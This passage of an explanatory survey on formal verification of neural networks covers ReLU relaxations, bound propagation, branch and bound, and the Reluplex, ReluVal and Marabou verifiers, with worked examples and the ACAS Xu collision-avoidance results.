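# Neural network verification: combining deduction from single constraints with deduction over the whole network

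## Queries, bounds and the two levels of deduction

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained network never gives a forbidden output for inputs in a given range. Testing cannot prove this, because the range usually holds infinitely many inputs, and limiting each input to a few possible values hardly helps. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, and Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* that allowing only two values per pixel still leaves 2^784 images.

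In *Reluplex*, an early example from aviation, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks use sensor readings about an intruding aircraft to advise whether to turn. Among other things, the team proved that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away.

A verifier, the program that produces such proofs, uses most of its computation to work out what values each neuron can take. Some of its deductions need only one equation or one activation function, while others follow a quantity through several layers. Each kind of deduction gives results that the other doesn't, so several verifiers pass results back and forth between the two kinds.

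### The query

A feed-forward network computes in layers. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant, the bias. The result is its pre-activation z. It then applies an activation function to z, and this value, the post-activation a, goes on to the next layer. Most verification work concerns the rectified linear unit or ReLU, a = max(0, z), which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. For layer i, with weight matrix W and bias vector b,

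z⁽ⁱ⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾a⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾, a⁽ⁱ⁾ = max(0, z⁽ⁱ⁾),

where a⁽⁰⁾ is the input x. The last layer usually outputs its weighted sums as they are. Verification starts after training, so the weights are constants and only x varies.

A query consists of a network, an input region and a set of forbidden outputs, which Shmuel and Katz (2026) write as a triple in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*. The query is SAT (satisfiable) if some input in the region leads to a forbidden output, and UNSAT if none does. SAT is therefore the bad result, and a verifier that returns it normally also returns the input that leads to the forbidden output, called a counterexample.

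The usual example is local robustness. *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac, 2026) formulates it for an image that a classifier assigns to class c and a small number ε. The input region contains every image in which each pixel differs from the original by at most ε, and an output is forbidden if some other class scores at least as high as c. UNSAT then means that no perturbation of that size changes the classification of this image, but it doesn't establish robustness around other images.

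Many verifiers first simplify the query so that the network has a single output. For robustness, added layers can subtract the score of each other class from the score of c and output the smallest difference. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) shows that extra layers can express any combination of AND and OR over linear conditions in this way. The property then holds exactly when the minimum of the new output over the input region is positive. Any proven lower bound above zero settles the query as UNSAT, and any input with an output of zero or less settles it as SAT, so a verifier need not find the minimum itself.

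A verifier is sound if it answers UNSAT only when no counterexample exists and SAT only when one does. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every query of the kind it supports. An incomplete verifier may stop with "unknown". Proofs of soundness assume exact arithmetic, which computers seldom use. Singh and colleagues designed their method to be sound for floating-point arithmetic, and they say that Reluplex, among others, is not.

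### Phases, linear programs and the price of exactness

A ReLU has two linear pieces, called phases. In the active phase, z ≥ 0 and a = z; in the inactive phase, z ≤ 0 and a = 0. Suppose a verifier has shown that l ≤ z ≤ u for every input in the region. The neuron is always active if l ≥ 0 and always inactive if u ≤ 0. If l < 0 < u, the bounds rule out neither phase, and the neuron is called unstable.

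Once the phase of every neuron is fixed, all the constraints in the query are linear, provided the input region and the forbidden set are defined by linear constraints, as they usually are. The query is then a linear program. Solving a linear program means finding values for its variables that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities and, if required, minimise or maximise a linear expression. The standard algorithm is the simplex method. The version that Katz and colleagues describe keeps a trial value for every variable such that all the equations hold, though some values may be out of bounds. It repeatedly picks an out-of-bounds variable and changes its value, adjusting other variables to keep the equations true. It stops when every variable is within bounds, or when one is out of bounds and no other variable has room to bring it back, which proves that there is no solution.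 Simplex is fast in practice, and other algorithms solve any linear program in time polynomial in its size.

A complete verifier could solve a linear program for each combination of ReLU phases. With n unstable neurons, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each, so each network has at most 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations.

No known method avoids this growth in the worst case, because the problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and none has a known polynomial-time algorithm. Katz and colleagues claimed the result for ReLU networks in 2017, and Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and closed gaps in both halves of the proof. The original certificate for SAT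 was the counterexample itself, but the argument did not rule out that every counterexample needs an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the list of phases, which has one entry per ReLU and can be checked by solving one linear program. A standard theorem about linear programs then shows that a short counterexample also exists.

The other half of the proof translates 3SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true, into a network. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are truth values coded as 0 and 1, then 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) computes "x₁ or x₂ or x₃". But network inputs are real numbers and can lie between 0 and 1, so the first version of the construction allowed counterexamples that matched no truth assignment. Katz and colleagues later published a fix, and Sälzer and Lange give a different one.

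They also show that the problem remains hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, no matter how large the rest of the network is. Unsettled phases make a query hard to solve, and each phase that a verifier can settle by deduction halves the number of combinations left.

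### The relaxation of an unstable neuron

A verifier can also postpone the choice of phase. It replaces the exact ReLU by linear constraints that contain every point of the function and some others, a relaxation. To see where the usual one comes from, start with the exact encoding that Bunel and colleagues use. It has an extra variable δ, which is 0 in the inactive phase and 1 in the active phase:

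a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

For δ = 0 the third inequality forces a down to 0, and for δ = 1 the fourth forces a down to z. A program that mixes whole-number variables such as δ with real ones is a mixed-integer linear program, and general-purpose solvers exist for it; *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (2017) took this route with the solver Gurobi. If δ may take any value from 0 to 1, the program becomes an ordinary linear one. Eliminating δ leaves

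a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These inequalities enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), with z on the horizontal axis and a on the vertical. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) credits this triangle to Ehlers, whose *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) added such a linear approximation of the whole network to the search for phases. The denominator is u − l, the width of the interval from l to u. Shmuel and Katz misprint it as u + l, which would make the formula divide by zero for l = −2 and u = 2.

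The triangle has two lower edges, and some methods can afford only one. They use the line

a ≥ αz, with α anywhere in [0, 1].

This holds for every such α, since αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. The region between the lower and upper lines has area ½u(u − l) when α = 0 and ½(−l)(u − l) when α = 1. Singh and colleagues use whichever of these two values of α gives the smaller area. Later verifiers give each neuron its own α and search for the values that give the best final bound.

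All of these lines depend on l and u. The full triangle has area ½u(−l), so halving both bounds cuts it to a quarter. Tighter bounds therefore help even when they don't determine a neuron's phase. Relaxing one neuron at a time has limited precision however tight the bounds are, which is why some verifiers relate several neurons in a single inequality.

### Carrying bounds through the layers

The bounds l and u come from bound propagation, which starts at the input region and moves towards the output. A small network from Singh and colleagues shows how much depends on the method. It has inputs x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and computes

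z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂,
z₃ = a₁ + a₂, z₄ = a₁ − a₂,
y₁ = a₃ + a₄ + 1, y₂ = a₄,

where each a is the ReLU of the z with the same number. The property is that y₁ is always greater than y₂.

Interval arithmetic keeps a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. Both z₁ and z₂ lie in [−2, 2], so a₁ and a₂ lie in [0, 2], z₃ in [0, 4] and z₄ in [−2, 2]. This gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 2. These bounds only guarantee that y₁ − y₂ ≥ −1, so the verifier has to return "unknown". The bounds are correct but loose, because the calculation lets a₁ and a₂ reach 2 at the same time. This is impossible, since a₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and a₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1.

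Bounding each neuron above and below by linear expressions in the inputs x₁ and x₂ preserves some of this dependence. A weighted sum of linear expressions is also linear, so the bounds lose precision only at unstable ReLUs. The upper line of the triangle gives a₁ ≤ ½z₁ + 1 = ½(x₁ + x₂) + 1 and likewise a₂ ≤ ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1. x₂ cancels in the sum, which leaves z₃ ≤ x₁ + 2 and hence z₃ ≤ 3. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) introduced this style of analysis for neural networks with the verifier ReluVal, which was on average 200 times faster than the solver-based tools of the time.

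The improvement is not enough to prove the property. Going forward through the network gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ ¼(x₁ + x₂) + 1½. The upper bound on y₂ can reach 2, so the lower bound on y₁ − y₂ is still −1. Both outputs contain a₄, but the forward calculation replaces a₄ with its lower bound in y₁ and its upper bound in y₂ before subtracting.

Backward substitution starts at the output with the quantity of interest and replaces the neurons in it, layer by layer, until only inputs remain. Here the quantity is y₁ − y₂ = a₃ + a₄ + 1 − a₄ = a₃ + 1, so a₄ cancels before it is relaxed. Since z₃ ≥ 0, neuron 3 is active and a₃ = z₃ = a₁ + a₂. The linear lower bounds a₁ ≥ 0 and a₂ ≥ 0 then give y₁ − y₂ ≥ 1, so the property holds.

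| | Intervals | Linear expressions in the inputs | Backward substitution | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on z₃ | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Lower bound on y₁ − y₂ | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

DeepPoly, the system of Singh and colleagues, works this way. So does CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) developed in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* for ReLU and for curved functions such as the sigmoid. To bound an expression from below, both systems at each step replace a neuron with its lower line if its coefficient is positive and with its upper line if the coefficient is negative. To bound it from above, they do the reverse. These steps end with one linear function of the input, c₁x₁ + … + cₖxₖ + d. If every input may move by at most ε from a centre, the minimum of this function is its value at the centre minus ε(|c₁| + … + |cₖ|),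 so no solver is needed. Zhang and colleagues report computing a bound for a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

The method is this fast only if each unstable neuron contributes a single lower line, because with two lines per neuron, a sum with p positive coefficients would have 2^p possible lower bounds. The method also needs l and u for all earlier neurons before it can draw their lines, so it has to repeat the backward pass for each layer in turn. According to Singh and colleagues, bounding one neuron takes on the order of n²L steps in a network of L layers with at most n neurons each.

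A linear program over the full triangles keeps both lower lines and gives a bound at least as tight from the same l and u. It takes longer, and Bunel and colleagues identify the time spent solving linear programs as a bottleneck in large networks. Neither approach is complete by itself. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) explains that a positive lower bound verifies the property, and that otherwise the answer is unknown until refinement or a counterexample settles it.

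### One constraint at a time, or the whole network

A constraint-level deduction uses a single linear equation or activation constraint and the current bounds of its variables. For example, if a₁ = max(0, z₁) and a₁ ≥ 1, then z₁ ≥ 1. These deductions take little computation. They can also run in any direction, so a condition on the output can tighten the bounds on a hidden neuron or an input. Reluplex made its deductions this way.

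A network-level deduction uses the connections between layers. Backward substitution is the clearest example, since the cancellation of a₄ above involves two outputs and the neuron they share, and cannot be derived from either output's equation alone. Interval propagation is a borderline case because each step uses a single constraint and only the order of the steps comes from the network.

The two levels can feed each other. Keep the first layer of the small network, with x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1], and attach one further neuron and an output:

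z₅ = a₁ + a₂ − 3, y = a₁ + a₅.

Let the forbidden outputs be y ≥ 1. At the constraint level, a₁ and a₂ lie in [0, 2], so z₅ lies in [−3, 1] and a₅ in [0, 1]. The inequality a₁ + a₅ ≥ 1 then implies only that a₁ ≥ 0, which was already known. No other equation tightens a bound, so the deduction stops with three unstable neurons.

Backward substitution has already shown that a₁ + a₂ ≤ 3. This tightens the bound on z₅ to z₅ ≤ 0, so neuron 5 is inactive and its activation constraint becomes the linear equation a₅ = 0. Deduction from single constraints then reduces the output condition to a₁ ≥ 1, so neuron 1 is active and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. Since neither input exceeds 1, neither can be negative, which shrinks the input region to a quarter of its former area.

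Network-level propagation now starts from tighter bounds. The range of z₂ = x₁ − x₂ shrinks from [−2, 2] to [−1, 1], so the linear upper bound on a₂ drops to a₂ ≤ ½z₂ + ½, while a₁ = x₁ + x₂ no longer needs relaxation. Together they give a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½ ≤ 2½, where the bound was previously 3. Two of the eight phase combinations remain. The query is SAT, for example at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and this input is still in the region because sound deductions remove only areas that contain no counterexamples.

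A tighter bound settles a phase, the settled phase turns an activation constraint into a linear one, and the linear constraint gives tighter bounds. A verifier repeats this cycle until nothing changes or the gains are no longer worth the time.

### Branch and bound

Usually some neurons are still unstable at that point. The verifier then makes a case split on one of them, dividing the query into two subproblems, one with z ≥ 0 and a = z, the other with z ≤ 0 and a = 0. Each subproblem fixes the neuron's phase, which removes its relaxation error and gives the deductions above a new starting point. In the network of Singh and colleagues, the subproblem where neuron 1 is inactive has a₁ = 0 and so z₄ = −a₂ ≤ 0. Neuron 4 is therefore inactive too and needs no split in this subproblem. Even plain intervals prove the property there, since y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ = 0.

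Repeated splitting with bound tightening in every subproblem is branch and bound, a technique used in optimisation since 1960. Bunel and colleagues showed that several earlier verifiers, including Reluplex, are special cases of it. The verifier keeps a list of open subproblems, starting with the original query. It takes one from the list and computes a lower bound on the output. If the bound is positive, the subproblem contains no counterexample and the verifier discards it. If running the network on a concrete input from the subproblem gives an output of zero or less, the search ends with the answer SAT. If neither happens, the verifier splits the subproblem and adds both halves to the list. If the list becomes empty, the answer is UNSAT.

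Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, describe the search as a tree with the original query at the root. Each branch adds one phase decision, so each node represents the combination of phases chosen on the path to it. Bound propagation at a node can show that this combination is impossible, which rules out everything below the node, or it can imply the phases of more neurons. Isac describes the same search with a linear program at each node. If the program has no solution, the node is UNSAT. Otherwise, the verifier checks whether the solution it found also satisfies the exact activation functions. If so, the solution is a counterexample, and if not, the verifier splits.

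The bounding step can be any sound incomplete method. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) leaves this step open in its pseudocode for an approximate verifier such as DeepPoly. Splitting makes the search complete, because every path eventually fixes all the phases and leaves an exact linear program. Solving that program matters because bounds that ignore how the phase decisions restrict the inputs can stay loose even after the last split.

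A verifier can also split the input region instead of the ReLU phases. This works for networks like those of ACAS Xu, which have five inputs, but an image has hundreds of input dimensions. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) calls input splitting inefficient in such cases and considers only splits on ReLUs. To choose a ReLU to split, verifiers rank the candidate neurons by an estimate of how much each split would raise the lower bound.

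The number of splits a query needs depends on the quality of the bounds. Bunel and colleagues give a network with two inputs in [−2, 2], hidden sums z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = −x₁ − x₂, and output y = −a₁ − a₂, where aᵢ = max(0, zᵢ). The task is to prove y > −5. Interval bounds allow a₁ and a₂ to reach 4 together, which gives only y ≥ −8. Splitting on the first neuron is enough to complete the proof. Where z₁ ≥ 0, the second neuron is inactive, so y = −(x₁ + x₂) ≥ −4, and the other half is symmetric. Backward substitution reaches −4 without splitting. It uses the upper bounds a₁ ≤ ½z₁ + 2 and a₂ ≤ ½z₂ + 2, and since z₂ = −z₁, their sum is at most 4. On larger networks, the better bound takes more computation at every node of the tree, so it speeds up a verifier only if it removes enough nodes to make up for the extra time.

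## Reluplex: deduction from one constraint at a time

Reluplex combines the simplex method with a few extra rules for ReLUs and ignores the order of the layers. It gives each neuron two variables, z and a, and stores the condition a = max(0, z) for each pair. It also stores the weighted sums as linear equations, and a lower and an upper bound for every variable. Each deduction uses one equation or one pair.

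Katz and colleagues built Reluplex as part of a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which decides formulas that mix logic with, for instance, arithmetic. A general SMT solver can treat a ReLU as "inactive or active", but then it may have to run simplex for every combination of phases. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes the main idea of Reluplex as delaying these case splits.

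### Repairs before splits

Simplex writes each equation as a row, with one variable alone on the left. The solver can directly change only the variables on the right, and their values determine those on the left. To change a variable on the left, the solver first pivots, which means it solves that variable's row for one of the variables on the right and substitutes the result into all the other rows. Pivoting does not change the set of solutions.

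Katz and colleagues demonstrate the method on a network with one input and two ReLUs, z₁ = x, z₂ = −x and y = a₁ + a₂. The query asks for an x in [0, 1] that gives a y in [0.5, 1]. Each equation gets an extra variable whose bounds are both zero:

s₁ = z₁ − x, s₂ = z₂ + x, s₃ = y − a₁ − a₂.

All variables start at 0, and the solver corrects one violation after another.

| Step | x | z₁ | a₁ | z₂ | a₂ | y | Next violation |
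|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y ≥ 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | s₃ = 0 |
| Raise a₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₁ = max(0, z₁) |
| Raise z₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | s₁ = 0 |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | s₂ = 0 |
| Lower z₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | none |

Raising z₁ is a ReLU repair, and the other changes are ordinary simplex steps. The answer is SAT with x = 0.5, and the solver never had to choose a phase. (Katz and colleagues say that this network always returns its input. Their equations compute |x|, which is the same thing on the range in question.)

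The solver can usually repair a pair in two ways. If z = −2 and a = 3, it can set z to 3 or a to 0. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) leaves this choice to heuristics. The paper also explains that Reluplex leaves ReLUs violated for so long because many of them may turn out to be irrelevant to the property.

A repair can push other variables out of bounds, and correcting those can break the same ReLU again. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits on it when the count reaches 5, a limit that worked well in the team's experiments. The limit also guarantees that the search ends, provided the simplex steps follow a selection rule that prevents cycling.

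Bunel and colleagues classify the repairs as a heuristic search for a counterexample. If the search finds one, the query is SAT. A failed search doesn't prove that the query is UNSAT, because the solver must first find a contradiction in every subproblem.

*Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022) improves the search by replacing the separate repairs with steps that reduce the combined violation of all ReLUs. The new method solved 730 of 990 test queries, while the Reluplex procedure solved 263. Both methods solved all the queries in one group of 90, but the new one took about a fifth of the time.

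### Deductions from rows and from ReLUs

If a row is x = y + z, with y ≥ 1 and z ≥ 1, then x ≥ 2. In general, the lower bound of the variable on the left is the sum of the smallest values that the terms on the right can take. A term with a positive coefficient is smallest at its variable's lower bound, and a term with a negative coefficient is smallest at its variable's upper bound. The upper bound of the variable on the left is likewise the sum of the terms' largest values. This deduction is interval arithmetic on a single equation, and the solver can apply it whatever the current trial values are.

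The solver derives bounds from a ReLU in a similar way. If a = max(0, z) and z ≤ 5, it can tighten the bound a ≤ 7 to a ≤ 5. A positive lower bound on either z or a shows that the neuron is active, so the solver no longer needs to split on that neuron.

The split rule in the Reluplex paper changes only the bound on z, to z ≥ 0 in one half and z ≤ 0 in the other. In the active half that isn't quite enough, because z = 1 and a = 2 satisfy the bounds but not the ReLU. The solver also needs the equation a = z, which the paper's completeness proof takes for granted. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, obtains the equation from a bound. It adds a variable t = a − z for each ReLU, which is never negative, and t ≤ 0 then forces a = z. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) lists the eight rules that Marabou uses for a ReLU. One raises a negative lower bound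 on a to zero. The others are as follows, with example numbers:

| From | follows | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| z ≤ 5 | a ≤ 5 | |
| a ≤ 5 | z ≤ 5 | |
| z ≥ −3 | t ≤ 3 | |
| t ≤ 3 | z ≥ −3 | |
| z ≥ 0 | t ≤ 0 | active |
| a ≥ 2 | t ≤ 0 | active |
| t ≥ 2 | a ≤ 0 | inactive |

If a new lower bound exceeds the variable's upper bound, the current subproblem has no solution. Reluplex then undoes a split, or returns UNSAT if there is none to undo. It can also undo several splits at once. For example, if it has made eight nested splits and finds a contradiction that already followed after the fifth, it drops the sixth, seventh and eighth without trying their other halves.

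### New rows from pivoting

Each pivot substitutes one row into others, so after a few pivots a row can combine several of the network's original equations. Such a row may give bounds that no original row gives. The first layer of the small network in the previous section is an example:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂, with x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1].

Suppose that both neurons are active, so that z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0. The first equation gives x₁ = z₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 − 1 = −1, and the second gives x₁ = z₂ + x₂ ≥ 0 − 1 = −1. Neither bound is new. But if the solver solves the first equation for x₂, substitutes the result into the second and then solves that for x₁, it arrives at the row

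x₁ = ½z₁ + ½z₂,

from which x₁ ≥ 0 follows at once. The unknown x₂ has dropped out, and half of the input region with it.

Simplex produces these rows anyway, so the only extra work is calculating the bounds. Many simplex programs do this sparingly, but Katz and colleagues found it worthwhile because every settled phase removes a possible split. After each pivot, Reluplex tightened the bounds of the variable that had just moved to the left side of its row, and every few thousand pivots it went through all the rows. The team often found that once Reluplex had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the tighter bounds had settled all the others.

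The solver doesn't look for useful combinations, however. It pivots to correct a violation, and the helpful row may never appear.

### The ACAS Xu experiment

The 45 collision-avoidance networks were a candidate replacement for a lookup table of more than 2 GB, and together they take up less than 3 MB. There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds. It has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each and five outputs, which score the advisories "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The advisory with the lowest score is chosen.

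Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on one network and others on most or all of the networks. The last column of the table below gives the greatest number of nested splits, averaged over the networks.

| | Situation and required advice | Networks and answers | Total hours | Nested splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" below a threshold | 41 UNSAT, 4 timeouts | 109.6 | 47 |
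| φ₂ | Same situation: "clear of conflict" not the worst score | 1 UNSAT, 35 SAT | 23.0 | 55 and 44 |
| φ₃ | Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 UNSAT | 7.8 | 22 |
| φ₄ | Slower intruder ahead, moving away: not "clear of conflict" | 42 UNSAT | 3.5 | 21 |
| φ₅ | Intruder near, from the left: "strong right" | 1 UNSAT | 5.4 | 46 |
| φ₆ | Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 UNSAT | 50.1 | 50 |
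| φ₇ | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 timeout | – | – |
| φ₈ | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 SAT | 11.1 | 69 |
| φ₉ | Intruder near after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 UNSAT | 27.7 | 48 |
| φ₁₀ | Distant intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 UNSAT | 5.5 | 49 |

Reluplex settled 166 of 171 queries. An average query took about five minutes for φ₄ and more than two and a half hours for φ₁. No search came near 300 nested splits, which supports the idea that most ReLUs never need to be split.

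The team judged the violations of φ₂ acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory. The counterexample to φ₈ confirmed a difference between the network and the lookup table that simulations had also shown, and the plan was to retrain the network.

The team also tested local robustness around five inputs, and the time required depended heavily on the size of the region. For one input, Reluplex took 14,560 seconds to prove that changes of up to 0.1 leave the advice the same, 1,331 seconds for changes of up to 0.05, and 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01.

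Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general solvers on eight simple properties of two of the networks, with a four-hour limit. Reluplex solved all eight, seven in under ten seconds and the other in 93 seconds. Among the SMT solvers, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and CVC4 and Z3 solved none. The mixed-integer solver Gurobi solved three in about a second each and ran out of time whenever it had to split. All eight queries were satisfiable, so the test measured how fast the solvers find a counterexample, not how well they prove that none exists.

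The result for Gurobi also depends on the encoding of the ReLUs, which used one very large constant M instead of the bounds l and u. When Gurobi relaxes the choice of phase and allows a value halfway between the two, a can be as large as M/2 at z = 0, where the ReLU gives 0. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used the same kind of program but computed tight bounds first. Their verifier was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest perturbation that changes a classification. In one test on digit images, a query took 3.5 seconds on average. When they calculated the bounds for all possible images instead of just the permitted perturbations, it took 58 seconds, and the search visited about 650 nodes instead of two. The quality of the bounds seems to matter more here than whether the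 solver has special rules for ReLUs.

ACAS Xu became a standard benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes it, with 186 queries, including the first four properties on all 45 networks.

### What a row leaves out

Pivoting can recover a dependence between variables only through linear equations. No linear equation connects a to z at an unstable neuron, so the substitution stops there. Adding the two first-layer equations above gives z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ ≤ 2, but the next layer contains a₁ + a₂. While both neurons are unstable, Reluplex can't improve on the interval bound of 4 for this sum, because the row for a₁ + a₂ doesn't show that both terms depend on x₁ and x₂.

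Splitting on one of the neurons restores the connection but creates a second subproblem. In a network with several layers, the same loss happens at each layer, and loose bounds in one layer make more neurons unstable in the next.

### ReluVal: symbolic intervals and smaller input regions

Wang, Pei and colleagues took the opposite approach in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*. Their verifier, ReluVal, carries linear expressions in the inputs forward through the layers, without a simplex solver or repairs.

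Their example is a small steering network whose output must not exceed 20. Plain intervals give the range [0, 22], while the linear expressions give [6, 16], which proves the property. The second range is exact because both hidden neurons are always active.

At an unstable neuron, ReluVal loses much of this information. It replaces the lower expression with 0 and replaces the upper expression with its maximum, a constant, unless that expression is positive throughout the region. It does not yet use the sloping upper line of the triangle. For a₁ + a₂ in the example above, it therefore gets the same bound of 4 as Reluplex.

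ReluVal compensates by splitting the input region. If it halves the range of x₂, then a₁ ≤ 2 and a₂ ≤ 1 in one half, and a₁ ≤ 1 and a₂ ≤ 2 in the other, so the bound drops to 3. Wang and colleagues prove that when each input range is split into N equal parts, the excess width of the output interval is at most 2Lw/N, where w is the width of the input region and L limits the factor by which the network can widen an interval. This error limit shrinks as N grows, but with five inputs, halving every range creates 32 boxes.

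The choice of which input range to split matters, so ReluVal estimates how strongly each input affects the output, multiplies this by the width of the input's range, and halves the range with the largest product. If the output can only rise or only fall as an input increases, ReluVal checks just the two ends of that input's range. It also runs the network on the midpoint of each box, which may be a counterexample. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes that the input region has to be a box, with a separate range for each input, which suits ACAS Xu.

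ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex, but the speed-up varied widely between properties. For φ₆ it was a factor of 4,729, with ReluVal taking 47 seconds and Reluplex 61 hours. For φ₃ it was about two, and for φ₂ the verifiers were almost equally fast. Over the ten original properties, the total running time fell by a factor of about 6.4, which would be larger if Reluplex had finished every query. ReluVal completed φ₁ in about four hours, whereas Reluplex had reached no conclusion after more than five days. Part of the gain may come from hardware, because ReluVal can process many boxes in parallel on separate processor cores.

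The comparison also exposed rounding errors in Reluplex, which uses ordinary floating-point numbers because Katz and colleagues estimate that exact arithmetic would be at least ten times slower. Reluplex measures the accumulated error every 5,000 pivots and recalculates the rows from the original equations if the error exceeds 10⁻⁶. Even with these checks, it returned false counterexamples for two networks, so Wang and colleagues left them out of the test of φ₂. ReluVal rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so its intervals always contain the exact values.

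Input splitting worked less well on images. On a digit classifier with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 512 neurons, ReluVal proved 956 of 1,000 images robust when each pixel could change by at most 1, and 721 when it could change by at most 2. For larger changes, the share of images proved robust soon fell towards zero and more queries timed out.

ReluVal also calculates bounds only from input to output. Reluplex can use a condition on the output to tighten the bounds of a hidden neuron, but ReluVal uses it only to decide whether a box is finished.

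## Marabou: a solver and a network reasoner that exchange bounds

The developers of Reluplex and several new colleagues released Marabou in 2019. It combines the deductions of Reluplex with symbolic propagation like ReluVal's. Both methods run in one search, and each can use the bounds the other has found.

Marabou is a new program rather than an extension of Reluplex. Reluplex used an external library, GLPK, for its simplex steps, and constantly translating queries and results slowed it down. Ready-made simplex solvers also tend to set variables exactly to their bounds, although a ReLU often needs a value in between. They also give little access to the rows from which a verifier can derive new bounds. Marabou's developers therefore wrote their own simplex core.

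Marabou also supports activation functions other than the ReLU. A programmer can add any function made of linear pieces by supplying four operations that check whether the current values satisfy the function, propose repairs, list the linear cases for a split, and derive bounds. For example, the cases for y = max(x₁, x₂) are y = x₁ with x₁ ≥ x₂ and y = x₂ with x₂ ≥ x₁.

### The main loop and the exchange

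Marabou's main loop closely follows Reluplex's, with simplex steps, repairs and splits. In each round, it splits if an activation constraint has reached its repair limit. Otherwise it looks for contradictory bounds, then a violated linear constraint, then a violated activation constraint. It deals with the first problem it finds, and returns SAT if it finds none.

Marabou's main addition is a network reasoner, which stores how the layers are connected. It uses the symbolic method of Wang, Pei and colleagues to bound each hidden neuron by linear expressions in the inputs. Marabou uses heuristics to choose when to run it.

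Each run of the network reasoner starts from the tightest bounds and the phases that the search has found, including those from splits and from conditions on the output. If the linear expressions then give a tighter bound or settle a phase, Marabou adds this result to the search, and the next deductions from rows and ReLUs use it. The solver and the network reasoner exchange only bounds on individual variables and phases of individual neurons, so the simplex core receives a neuron's range but not the linear expressions that produced it.

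### A query that needs both levels

Consider a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1] and

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 2, z₂ = x₁ + x₂ + 3, z₃ = x₁ − 0.25,
z₄ = 4a₁ − 4a₂,
y₁ = a₁ + a₄, y₂ = a₃.

The second layer passes a₁ and a₃ on unchanged. An output is forbidden if y₁ ≥ 3.5 and y₂ ≤ 0.2 hold together.

Deduction from single constraints starts with the second condition. It gives a₃ ≤ 0.2, so z₃ ≤ 0.2 and x₁ ≤ 0.45, and therefore a₁ ≤ 3.45. The first condition, a₁ + a₄ ≥ 3.5, then requires a₄ ≥ 0.05. Neuron 4 must be active, with z₄ ≥ 0.05. The equation for z₄ tightens one more bound each on a₁ and a₂, and then progress stops:

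| | From the input region | After constraint-level deduction |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | [−1, 1] | [−1, 0.45] |
| a₁ | [0, 4] | [1.0125, 3.45] |
| a₂ | [1, 5] | [1, 3.4375] |
| z₄ | [−20, 12] | [0.05, 9.8] |

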